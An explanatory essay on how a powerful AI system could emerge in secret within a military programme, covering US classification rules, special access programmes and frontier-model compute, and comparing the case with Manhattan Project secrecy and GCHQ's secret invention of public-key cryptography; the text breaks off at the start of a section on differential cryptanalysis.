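# How a capable AI system might first emerge inside a secret military programme

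## Classification, need-to-know and what there is to hide

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Private companies build nearly all publicly known frontier models, and armed forces are among their customers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the US Department of Defense runs commercial frontier models on its classified systems and its ordinary networks. The department adapts some of them to military work and keeps much of what it does with them secret.

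A secret military programme that built a powerful AI system first would have a secret lead, which is the time between a discovery made in secret and the same discovery being made or disclosed in public. People who suspect a long lead often have the Cold War in mind, when the US military had many kinds of advanced technology before anyone else did. Like nuclear physics and cryptography, AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. Some people outside the field believe that the US government already has stronger models than the companies do, but people who work in AI mostly assume that the companies' models are stronger.

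The American rules are the easiest to study because the government now publishes them. The Federation of American Scientists (2013), a group that tracks government secrecy, noted that the Pentagon's 2013 instruction on its most restricted programmes replaced a 1997 version that officials had considered too sensitive to release.

### Who may know what

Classification is an official's decision that disclosing a piece of information could damage national security. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Pentagon's 2024 rules on secret programmes cite as their basis, sets three levels. Information is Confidential if disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "damage", Secret if "serious damage", and Top Secret if "exceptionally grave damage". The official must be able to identify or describe the damage.

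The order also has limits that matter for AI. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or helped produce. If a company finds a better training method with its own staff and money, that method is a trade secret, and officials cannot classify it under the order unless the government gains control of it, for instance through a contract. Officials may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, or classify anything to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. They must also set an end date for the classification, normally within ten years and at most 25, with exceptions for matters such as key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

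In practice, officials apply the classification rules loosely. Hundreds of Pentagon officials can make original classification decisions, and in an August 2026 public notice the Pentagon admitted to high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). A Secret marking is therefore poor evidence that a document contains anything remarkable. The Pentagon's remedy is a pilot in which an AI system manages the classification decisions.

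Ruth Halloran, an invented engineer, works for a defence contractor and holds a Top Secret clearance, which means that the government has investigated her and judged her fit to hold secrets up to that level. To read any of them, she must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, which the order defines as a finding that she requires specific classified information to perform or assist in an authorised government function. Halloran adapts an AI model to pick out submarines in sonar recordings. She may study the recordings but not look up the patrol routes of the American submarines that made them, even if the routes are classified below her clearance level.

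If the Pentagon then decides that ordinary Top Secret handling is too weak for the sonar project, it can create a special access programme (SAP), which limits access more strictly than its classification level alone would. Only six department and agency heads, or their principal deputies, may create one unless the President authorises someone else. Either the law must require the programme, or they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules are not enough. Under the order, the number of people with access should be "reasonably small".

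The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) is stricter and limits access to the fewest people necessary. Halloran must have a need-to-know and the right clearance, meet the programme's personnel security requirements, and be someone who will contribute to running or overseeing the work. Under the department's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), someone already in the programme must nominate her. She then signs a further agreement and can be given random polygraph tests.

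Inside the programme, Halloran's work is compartmentalised, meaning that each group knows its own part of the project and few people know the whole. The Pentagon arranges its SAPs in tiers, with broad "umbrellas" at the top, then compartments, then sub-compartments. People with access to one tier can normally see the tiers beneath it. Halloran belongs to a sub-compartment for sonar, while a colleague down the corridor, in a different sub-compartment, adapts a model to plan patrols. Neither may tell the other what their model can do, but a director with access to the compartment above can see both. The Pentagon relaxes this slightly for one family of SAPs by letting the official who approves access consider whether a newcomer would help related programmes work together, but it doesn't allow this for the more restricted family.

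How much Halloran can say at home depends on the kind of SAP:

- In an acknowledged programme, the government admits that the programme exists and classifies its details. Halloran may confirm that there is such a programme, and has to stop there.
- In an unacknowledged programme, commonly called a black programme, the government does not admit the programme's existence to anyone without authorisation. Halloran needs some other account of how she spends her days.
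- A waived programme is an unacknowledged programme that the Pentagon reports to only a handful of people in Congress, under an exception in the U.S. Code's *Title 10*.

The size of that handful depends on the source. The Federation of American Scientists counted eight senior members of the defence committees in 2013. The 2024 instruction allows a somewhat wider group from each defence and intelligence committee, within that committee's area of responsibility: the chair, the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party), the staff directors and one security manager. An ordinary member of the House Armed Services Committee could therefore get a briefing on Halloran's black programme, but would have no right to one if the Secretary of Defense had waived the programme.

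### Four secrets and three audiences

The phrase "secret programme" is imprecise, because a programme can hide four different things: that it exists, what its system can do, how the system works, and how the armed forces use it. With military AI in 2026, some of these are already public while others remain secret. The Pentagon's July 2025 AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are public knowledge, but The Intercept (2026) had to sue to obtain more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. One detail that emerged was that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. This request, which concerns what the system will do for its users, stayed hidden for more than a year after the contract became public.

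A public office can still withhold a lot of information. The Pentagon's main AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Its redesigned website names only two officials, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). The new name does not mark a technical milestone. Researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than today's, and the name is not evidence that the office has one.

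The four secrets also affect one another. Using a system in war reveals some of what it can do. A rival that learns something is possible no longer has to wonder whether to try it, which may be very valuable even if the rival learns nothing about the method.

A programme may also be secret from some groups but not others. The public, the legislature and rival states learn about it by different means and at different times. Legislators may receive a full briefing that they cannot repeat to voters. A rival's spies may know about a programme for years while the public paying for it does not, since spies have good reason to keep their successes quiet. The table applies both distinctions to Halloran's sonar programme, assuming it is unacknowledged but not waived.

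| | The public | Congress | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the programme exists | Hidden | Open to members of the responsible committees | Hidden, barring a spy or a leak |
| What the system can do | Hidden | Open to the same members, if they ask | Partly visible if US ships start finding submarines unusually often |
| How the system works | Hidden, though published research may describe similar methods | Open in principle; few members would go into it | Hidden until someone steals the method or the model |
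| How the navy uses it | Hidden | Open to the same members, if they ask | Partly visible at sea |

The atomic bomb, cryptography, stealth aircraft and Soviet biological weapons each have different entries in this grid, which the comparison below follows.

### What it takes to build a frontier model

A language model is a very large formula whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that start out random and are adjusted in training. Software feeds the model text cut into short fragments called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. The software then measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, which requires a good deal of knowledge and some ability to reason.

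This takes compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, which engineers count in single arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. A standard rule of thumb gives the amount:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the sum of roughly two operations per weight to make each prediction and four to work out the corrections. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. One Nvidia H100, the usual unit of AI computing capacity (hence "H100-equivalent"), performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in a hundred days. Training the model in that time would therefore take about 35,000 H100s. With cooling and supporting equipment, they would draw around 50 megawatts, about the average demand of 40,000 American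 homes. Models that use only some of their weights for each token need fewer operations, but frontier training runs can be much larger than this one.

Training a capable AI system requires bulky computing and power equipment, data, and skilled people. The data includes public text and computer code, licensed archives and, increasingly, material generated by other models. An army can add surveillance images or sonar recordings that no company has. Skilled people are harder to acquire. A large training run needs engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips working in step, and researchers who can tell from a bend in a curve that something went wrong two days earlier. Much of that skill comes from experience, and most people with that experience work for a few companies.

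Fine-tuning is further training, done after the main training, on smaller and more carefully chosen material, often by trial and reward. It turns a predictor of text into an assistant, a programmer or, in Halloran's case, a system that listens for submarines. It can cost far less than the main training, so a programme that starts from a finished model can do without most of the chips and nearly all of the electricity.

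The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a Pentagon plan under which copies of companies' models would train on classified material in accredited data centres. Previously, models on classified networks could read such material but not train on it. Reading a document to answer a question leaves a model's weights unchanged, but training on it changes them, and some of the contents may then appear in an answer to somebody else. Fortune (2026) raised the risk that training could expose information to the wrong people. For example, a model trained on both Halloran's sonar recordings and her colleague's patrol plans could reveal to each of them what need-to-know rules forbid them to tell each other.

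Unlike most earlier military secrets, a model's weights are the finished product, so anyone who copies them has the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a paperback. The thief still needs software and some chips to run the model, but not the data centre, training data or staff that produced it. By comparison, a spy who steals the drawings of a bomber still has to build the factory. Without the training recipe, the thief may struggle to make the next model or even to understand the stolen one.

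A company can also willingly give the military a copy of its model's weights. The military can then train that copy further in secret while the public version stays unchanged.

### How much the silence is worth

No public evidence shows that any military has a secret AI system ahead of the companies' best. From public evidence, the Pentagon looks like a customer trying to keep up. A defence official boasted to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home did the work of four hours on government systems. That complaint concerned GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform. It shows that ordinary military users lag behind, but it is weak evidence about whether a secret programme exists, since an official without a need-to-know would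 make the same complaint if one did.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the lack of evidence should count. Let *p* be the probability, before considering the silence, that a secret programme is ahead, and *q* the probability that such a programme would have stayed out of sight until now. If no such programme exists, silence is close to certain. The odds that one exists, given the silence, are then

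*q* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the starting probability that such a programme exists is 5%. The lack of public evidence lowers it to about 4.5% if such programmes stay hidden nine times in ten, and to about 0.5% if they stay hidden one time in ten.

So the disagreement is largely about *q*, which depends on what the programme is doing. Training a frontier model from scratch means buying tens of thousands of chips, using as much electricity as a town and hiring people whose former colleagues will wonder where they went. Compartments can keep most of those people from knowing the purpose, but they do not reduce the size of the building. For a programme like that, *q* is probably low, and several years of silence are some evidence against its existence. A small team that fine-tunes a copy of a company's model needs far fewer resources, so silence is almost no evidence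 against it.

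## The Manhattan Project, 1939–1949

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of developing a powerful technology in secret, and people who want the US government to run a crash programme in AI often borrow its name. More than 125,000 people worked on it at its peak and some 500,000 in all, at several hundred sites, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. By the end of 1945 the government had spent about $2 billion. More than four-fifths of that went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, where factories made the explosive material. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs, received about 4%.

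### How the physicists stopped publishing

The physics behind the Manhattan Project began as open research. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could split a uranium nucleus in two. This process, called fission, releases energy. If it also releases neutrons, they can split further nuclei. If each fission causes *k* more on average, a single fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions in the *n*th round. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. With *k* = 2, the eightieth round has about 10²⁴ fissions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, all eighty rounds take about a millionth of a second.

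Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about such a chain reaction since 1933. In early 1939 he urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work quiet. Fermi replied "Nuts!", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi thought caution meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

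Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, warning of bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments". Joliot did not answer, and in March his team published evidence that fission releases neutrons. Szilard's group then proposed by telegram that physicists still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

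Leading British physicists agreed to withhold results on fission, but Joliot refused in April 1939. In Weart's reconstruction, he believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, and saw that his team might lose the funding it needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. Later that month Joliot wrote to Szilard that he accepted the principle, but that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question, which his own refusal made impossible. The next French paper, which reported between three and four neutrons per fission, prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

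Szilard could not have hidden the general idea. It was "common knowledge" in 1939 that a bomb might be possible, according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a historical study of reactions to the discovery. But physicists could still withhold the details. President Roosevelt set up a uranium committee that October (Department of Energy, 2010), but it left censorship to the scientists. In spring 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting what turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement of how neutrons behave in carbon, but he complied after a senior colleague took Szilard's side.

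Wider restrictions came in June 1940, after two Berkeley physicists published the first step of Turner's route without realising what it led to. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. The committee cleared harmless papers and held back the rest, promising to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks this arrangement covered all American fission research, without any government involvement.

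The withheld carbon result may have mattered a great deal. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and Fermi's measurement showed that carbon would work. German scientists wrongly concluded that it would not and turned to heavy water, but they never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is hard to establish, since German leaders decided in 1942 against a full-scale bomb programme for other reasons too, including the time it would take.

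The lack of published fission research was also a clue that secret work was under way. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. An American journal printed the finding, but nobody abroad seemed to respond. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant near Voronezh, Flerov searched the foreign journals in the university library for responses. He found no fission papers at all, and the best-known physicists in the field were no longer publishing. He inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

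Flerov could draw that conclusion because physicists had published around a hundred papers on fission in 1939 alone. He could not have inferred anything from silence in a field that had always been quiet. Outsiders who track AI researchers today look for the same kind of drop in publishing. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already obtained a secret British report which concluded that a bomb was feasible.

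### Groves's system

The US Army took over the project in 1942, and General Leslie Groves, an engineer, took command that September. Groves later called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security", according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history. He applied the need-to-know rule even to generals, cabinet officials and members of Congress.

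His staff extended the rule from people to paper and equipment. They split factory blueprints so that no one recipient could work out what the plant was for. Suppliers were not allowed to make and assemble an item at the same place, and plant managers divided orders for raw materials among several firms. Los Alamos had the code name Site Y, and plutonium was called 94. The physicist Arthur Compton travelled as A. H. Comas, with a former Chicago policeman posing as his assistant. Workers at one Oak Ridge plant received a plausible but false account of what they were making. After the first bomb test, on 16 July 1945, the Army told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up.

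Some of the project's secrecy measures failed in ordinary ways. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Princeton, recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that his group had orders not to buy train tickets to New Mexico at the town's small station, where a rush of them would look odd. Feynman reasoned that if everyone else obeyed, one ticket would do no harm, so he bought his there. The group had been shipping crates of equipment to Albuquerque for weeks, and the clerk now learned who they were for.

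On 28 June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every American editor and broadcaster not to mention atomic energy, uranium, plutonium and related terms. Compliance was voluntary, and Groves had feared that the request would do more harm than good because it gave thousands of journalists a list of the subjects that mattered. The censors persuaded him to let newspapers near Hanford and Oak Ridge carry some local stories, such as the Army's seizure of farmland, because a total blackout would have drawn more attention.

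Groves believed that compartmentalisation made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs. Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because people could not put two and two together when "the two two's were in a different compartment". Neither man was impartial, and their claims cannot be tested.

In his memoir, Feynman describes taking over a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them what they were working on, they finished nine in three months, which is nine times the rate. But Feynman had also replaced a manager who had become absorbed in playing with the machines, and the group learned to run two or three problems at once. Feynman thought that telling the soldiers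 about their work made the difference, and he credited them with inventing several of the improved methods.

### Leaks, Congress and Senator Truman

The project's workers and their acquaintances talked a good deal. The official history that the Department of Energy released in 2014 records more than 1,500 leaks of secret information to unauthorised people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. That is about one for every 330 people who worked on the project. Agents also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage.

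Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk, and some of the alarms were false. In 1943 agents investigated several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached that the power of God was greater than the energy in uranium 235. The agents traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. More seriously, the head of Tennessee's draft office mentioned secret work near Oak Ridge on a weapon that might end the war, and several newspapers printed the remark before the censors had it withdrawn.

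While the sums were small, the Army could easily hide them from Congress by paying out of its general engineering budget. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year, so Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, briefed three leaders of the House in February and four senators in June. They got the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. Congressman Albert Engel had heard rumours of waste and threatened to object in public, and in May 1945 Groves took him and four other members of the appropriations committee around Oak Ridge. In all, the Army let twelve of the 531 members of Congress in on the secret before Hiroshima.

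Senator Harry Truman was not one of them, although his committee's job was to investigate waste in war production. When its investigators began asking about Hanford in June 1943, Stimson telephoned Truman and said the plant was part of a very important secret development. Truman called off the inquiry at once. Within weeks he had somehow learned enough to tell a friend in a letter that the plant was for a secret weapon involving an enormous explosion. He tried to look into the plant again in 1944, and Stimson refused him.

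Truman became vice president in January 1945 and still received no briefing on the project. Stimson mentioned a powerful new explosive to him on the evening of 12 April, after Roosevelt died and Truman took the oath as president. Stimson and Groves gave him a full account on 25 April, fifteen weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

### The green solution at Oak Ridge

The clearest case of secrecy making the project less safe comes from Oak Ridge in 1944. The plants there separated uranium 235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from the much more common uranium 238. Uranium that contains more than the natural 0.7% of uranium 235 is called enriched. The senior staff knew they were separating uranium but not how a bomb would work, and most of the people under them did not even know they were separating uranium. Army policy was to keep information about the bomb at Los Alamos.

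The Oak Ridge staff kept getting their measurements of uranium 235 wrong. According to Feynman, the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going there from Los Alamos to see why, over the Army's objections. While walking through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the enriched material in the same way. When they said yes, he asked whether it might explode. The Army took the resulting alarm as proof that it should never have let any information into the plant.

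Army officers knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb required, which Feynman remembered as something like 20 kilograms, and they believed the plant would never have that much in one place. They did not know that a far smaller amount can sustain a chain reaction in water, which slows neutrons and so makes them much better at splitting uranium 235. A tank of uranium solution would be unlikely to explode like a bomb, but it could release a burst of radiation strong enough to kill the people around it.

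J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had Emilio Segrè note where material would build up in the Oak Ridge plant. Robert Christy's group then calculated safe limits for solutions, while Richard Feynman's did the same for dry powder. Christy caught pneumonia, so Feynman went to Oak Ridge in his place. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stock of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall, which neutrons can pass through.

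The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them. He added, in words that Oppenheimer had given him, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Feynman then explained how neutrons behave, why the staff had to keep the boxes apart, and how cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, would make the solutions safe. The engineers formed groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

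Feynman told this story decades later, to entertain. *Feynman's War* (Galison, 1998), which draws on archival records, dates the decisive meeting to 25 April 1944. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the project's daily business, attended. The records also give the limits Feynman set for Oak Ridge. The plant could store any quantity of natural uranium. At 5% uranium 235, up to 30 pounds was safe in water. At 50%, the limit without added cadmium was 350 grams, less than a fiftieth of the amount Feynman remembered the Army worrying about. He also warned that a flood could make a safe store dangerous.

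Most of the danger still lay ahead. Oak Ridge had produced very little enriched uranium by then, and Los Alamos received pure nuclear material in quantities above 100 grams only from late 1944, according to Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems*. Workers at the larger planned plant would have handled far more material with the same habits.

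Understanding the physics did not by itself make people safe. The world's first four accidental chain reactions all happened at Los Alamos, in experiments run by people who knew what they were handling, and two of them each killed a physicist. At Oak Ridge, however, nobody on site could have recognised the hazard. Segrè noticed it by chance while visiting for another reason, and the Army had tried to prevent his visit.

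### What the spies passed on

Project leaders never found the German spies they expected, but the Soviet Union, an ally, had several spies in the project. Counterintelligence agents broke up Soviet spying at the Berkeley laboratory in 1943 and at Chicago in 1944, where they had suspects dismissed and posted some to harmless Army jobs. Officials writing the project's internal history in 1944 believed they had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount" of information, as Aftergood (2014) found in a page that had been overlooked in declassification.

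They were wrong, and it mattered most at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer had won scientists there more freedom to discuss the whole problem, including at a weekly seminar. That probably sped up the design of the bomb, but it also meant that a single spy could learn a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist refugee who arrived with the British team, had already passed on methods of enriching uranium. In 1945 he gave his Soviet courier the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives surrounding a plutonium core crush it evenly to start a chain reaction. Feynman, who lived in the same dormitory and once borrowed Fuchs's car to reach his dying wife in Albuquerque, learned only later that Fuchs had also used the car for spying.

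Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, independently offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1944 because he feared an American nuclear monopoly. He too supplied information on the plutonium bomb. Having two sources who did not know about each other helped Soviet officials rule out deception. British police arrested Fuchs in 1950. American codebreakers identified Hall at about the same time, but prosecutors never charged him, partly because a trial would have exposed the codebreaking.

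Stalin knew about the American project but did not immediately race to match it. The Soviet Union had cut back its atomic work after the German invasion of 1941, and Stalin ordered a rapid expansion only after the Potsdam Conference of July 1945, according to *The atomic bomb* (2026). On 29 August 1949 Soviet scientists exploded a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. The CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

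Estimates of how much time the spies saved vary widely. A congressional committee said in 1951 that they had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which implies a saving of two or three years. Other historians give lower estimates because the Soviet Union was short of uranium, and the stolen drawings did not help with that. Soviet secrecy also reduced the benefit. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the programme, could show the stolen papers to few colleagues, and Soviet teams repeated many of the measurements as a check. A saving of one to three years seems reasonable, though it depends on guesses about how the programme would have gone without the spies.

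The table shows when each audience found out.

| | American public | Congress | Soviet leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the project existed | 6 August 1945 | Twelve members by May 1945; the rest with the public | By about 1942 |
| That the bomb worked | 6 August 1945 | With the public | A hint from Truman on 24 July 1945 |
| How it worked | In outline in August 1945; the crushing of the core in 1951 | With the public, for nearly all members | In detail by June 1945 |
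| When and where the US would use it | 6 August 1945 | With the public | With the public |

Groves's system therefore hid the project well from Americans but poorly from the Soviet Union, which later became the most important rival. Soviet leaders knew about the project before Truman, who would order the bomb's use. How long the project stayed secretly ahead of public knowledge depends on which discovery one counts. Fermi's team ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, two years and eight months before the public heard of it. A working bomb stayed secret for only three weeks, because Truman's government used it almost as soon as it could.

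### Born secret

Days after Hiroshima, the government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a technical history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. It even described Szilard's attempt in 1939 to stop the publication of fission research, and Joliot's refusal. Groves supported the release because tens of thousands of former workers might start talking, and an official account would show them what they could discuss. The book left out the most sensitive engineering but described which methods had worked and roughly how large an effort they took. Soviet managers used it as a general guide and as a primer for newly recruited engineers, while the spies' material filled some of the gaps.

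By then Szilard had changed his position. CERN Courier recounts that he and James Franck, another physicist on the project, were among those who had warned that the underlying ideas could not stay secret and that control should be based on the materials.

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that it was safe to publish. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret", because no official has to classify the information first. The government reads the doctrine as covering even private work by people who have never held a clearance or taken public money, which Executive Order 13526 does not cover.

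The act also gave Congress a standing role. It set up a joint committee of 18 members and required the commission to keep them fully informed, so more legislators had access to the programme's secrets in peacetime than Groves had allowed during the war.

The doctrine that an idea can be born secret had its main test in court in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication for six months. Then a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter with much the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule on the doctrine.

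## Secret cryptography, 1969–1997

Congress applied the "born secret" doctrine only to nuclear information, not to cryptography, so mathematicians outside government could reinvent and publish a code that a government had already invented in secret. They did so in the 1970s, and around 1990 they did the same with a method of breaking codes.

In one way, these cases are a closer precedent for AI than the atomic bomb is. The cryptographers' secrets were pure knowledge, and one of them fitted on a page, whereas the Manhattan Project's secrets were of little use without factories that only a government could afford. The cryptographers' secrets also had great civilian value, since the mathematics that protects military orders protects bank payments too. A better way of training AI models would be a secret of this kind, although whoever found it would still need a data centre to build a frontier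 model with it.

### Non-secret encryption

In the 1960s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a key, the secret number or setting that controls the code. Armed forces had to distribute and guard huge quantities of keys. James Ellis worked on codes for the British government at CESG, a branch of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Like everyone else, he assumed that the recipient needed some secret in advance, because an eavesdropper who knew everything the recipient knew could read the same messages.

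Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* (1987) that a wartime report from the Bell Telephone company changed his mind. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a telephone call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, while the recipient, who knew exactly what he had added, could subtract it. The callers needed no shared key because the recipient took part in the encryption. Ellis wondered in bed one night whether the same could be done with ordinary coded messages, and within a few minutes he had a proof that it could.

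The proof uses three enormous look-up tables that anyone may own:

- The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender.
- The sender looks up that result together with the message in the second table, and sends back the coded message found there.
- The recipient looks up the coded message together with the original random number in the third table, and finds the message.

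An eavesdropper can hear both transmissions but doesn't have the random number, and the tables are too large and irregular to search backwards. Ellis set this out in January 1970 in a report marked Secret, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*. He called the idea non-secret encryption, but it is now known as public-key cryptography.

Ellis had shown that suitable tables could exist, but he had no practical way to produce them, and he considered his number theory weak. Nearly four years later his colleague Clifford Cocks found one. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, needed about a page. With very small numbers, the method works like this:

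1. The recipient picks two prime numbers, *p* = 3 and *q* = 11, keeps them secret and sends out their product, *n* = 33.
2. The sender wants to send the message 2. She raises it to the power *n* and keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*. Since 2³³ mod 33 = 8, she sends 8.
3. The recipient works out (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 20 and looks for a number that, multiplied by 33, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 20. That number is 17, because 33 × 17 = 561.
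4. The recipient calculates 8¹⁷ mod 33 = 2 and has the message.

Cocks did the decryption as two smaller calculations, one for each prime, which is faster and gives the same answer. An eavesdropper knows 33 and 8 but needs the two primes to find 17. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11, but splitting the product of two very large primes is much harder than multiplying them. Cocks estimated that an eavesdropper's work would grow roughly with the fourth root of *n*, which for a 200-digit product means about 10⁵⁰ steps. Mathematicians have since found faster factoring methods, and users have moved to larger primes.

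Malcolm Williamson, another CESG mathematician, described a different scheme in January 1974, in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, and later thought of a simpler one. In the simpler scheme, two people agree publicly on a base and a modulus, say 5 and 23. One secretly picks 6 and sends 5⁶ mod 23 = 8. The other secretly picks 15 and sends 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power, mod 23, and both get 2, which they can use as a key.

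Williamson did not write up the simpler scheme until August 1976. He explained in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976) that he delayed partly because he had come to doubt the whole theory, since he couldn't prove that his first method was secure. He also guessed that a small computer of the time would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key.

### The same ideas in public

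By then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University had presented the idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976. In November they published almost exactly the scheme that Williamson had written up in August. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described the cipher now known as RSA, after their initials. RSA lets the recipient choose the power that the sender uses, and Cocks's method is the special case in which that power is always *n*.

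The Americans knew nothing of the British work. GCHQ stayed silent for another twenty years, then put Ellis's account on its website in December 1997, less than a month after he died. The cryptographer Matt Blaze pointed other specialists to it on 16 December, calling it the most interesting paper he had seen in a while (Blaze 1997, *secret history of the development of PK crypto*). Diffie accepted that the British had made the same discovery, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. GCHQ released Ellis's original reports only in 2016, to accompany a speech by its director (The Aperiodical, *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*).

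GCHQ seems to have got little from its head start. In December 1977 Ellis wrote in an internal memo that his colleagues were only then considering applications, and that many worried about impostors. Public-key methods can guard against impostors with digital signatures, which a sender makes with a private key and anyone can check with the public one. Schneier says in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British never thought of signatures and did not see their invention as a way to manage keys. But Ellis wrote that the story began with the difficulty of managing keys. He was there, although he was writing seventeen years after his first report.

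### Differential cryptanalysis

The second discovery stayed secret for much longer. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM designed a cipher with technical advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. The US government adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) and published the whole algorithm, but not the reasons for its design.

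DES encrypts data in 64-bit blocks, using a 56-bit key and sixteen rounds. In each round the computer combines half of the block with some bits of the key, looks up the result in eight small tables called S-boxes, shuffles the output and combines it with the other half. It combines bits with an operation called XOR (⊕), which gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ.

An attacker who tries to follow one message through the rounds gets lost at once, because unknown key bits enter every S-box. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the S of RSA, instead followed the difference between two messages. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, describe the attack in detail. In outline it has four steps:

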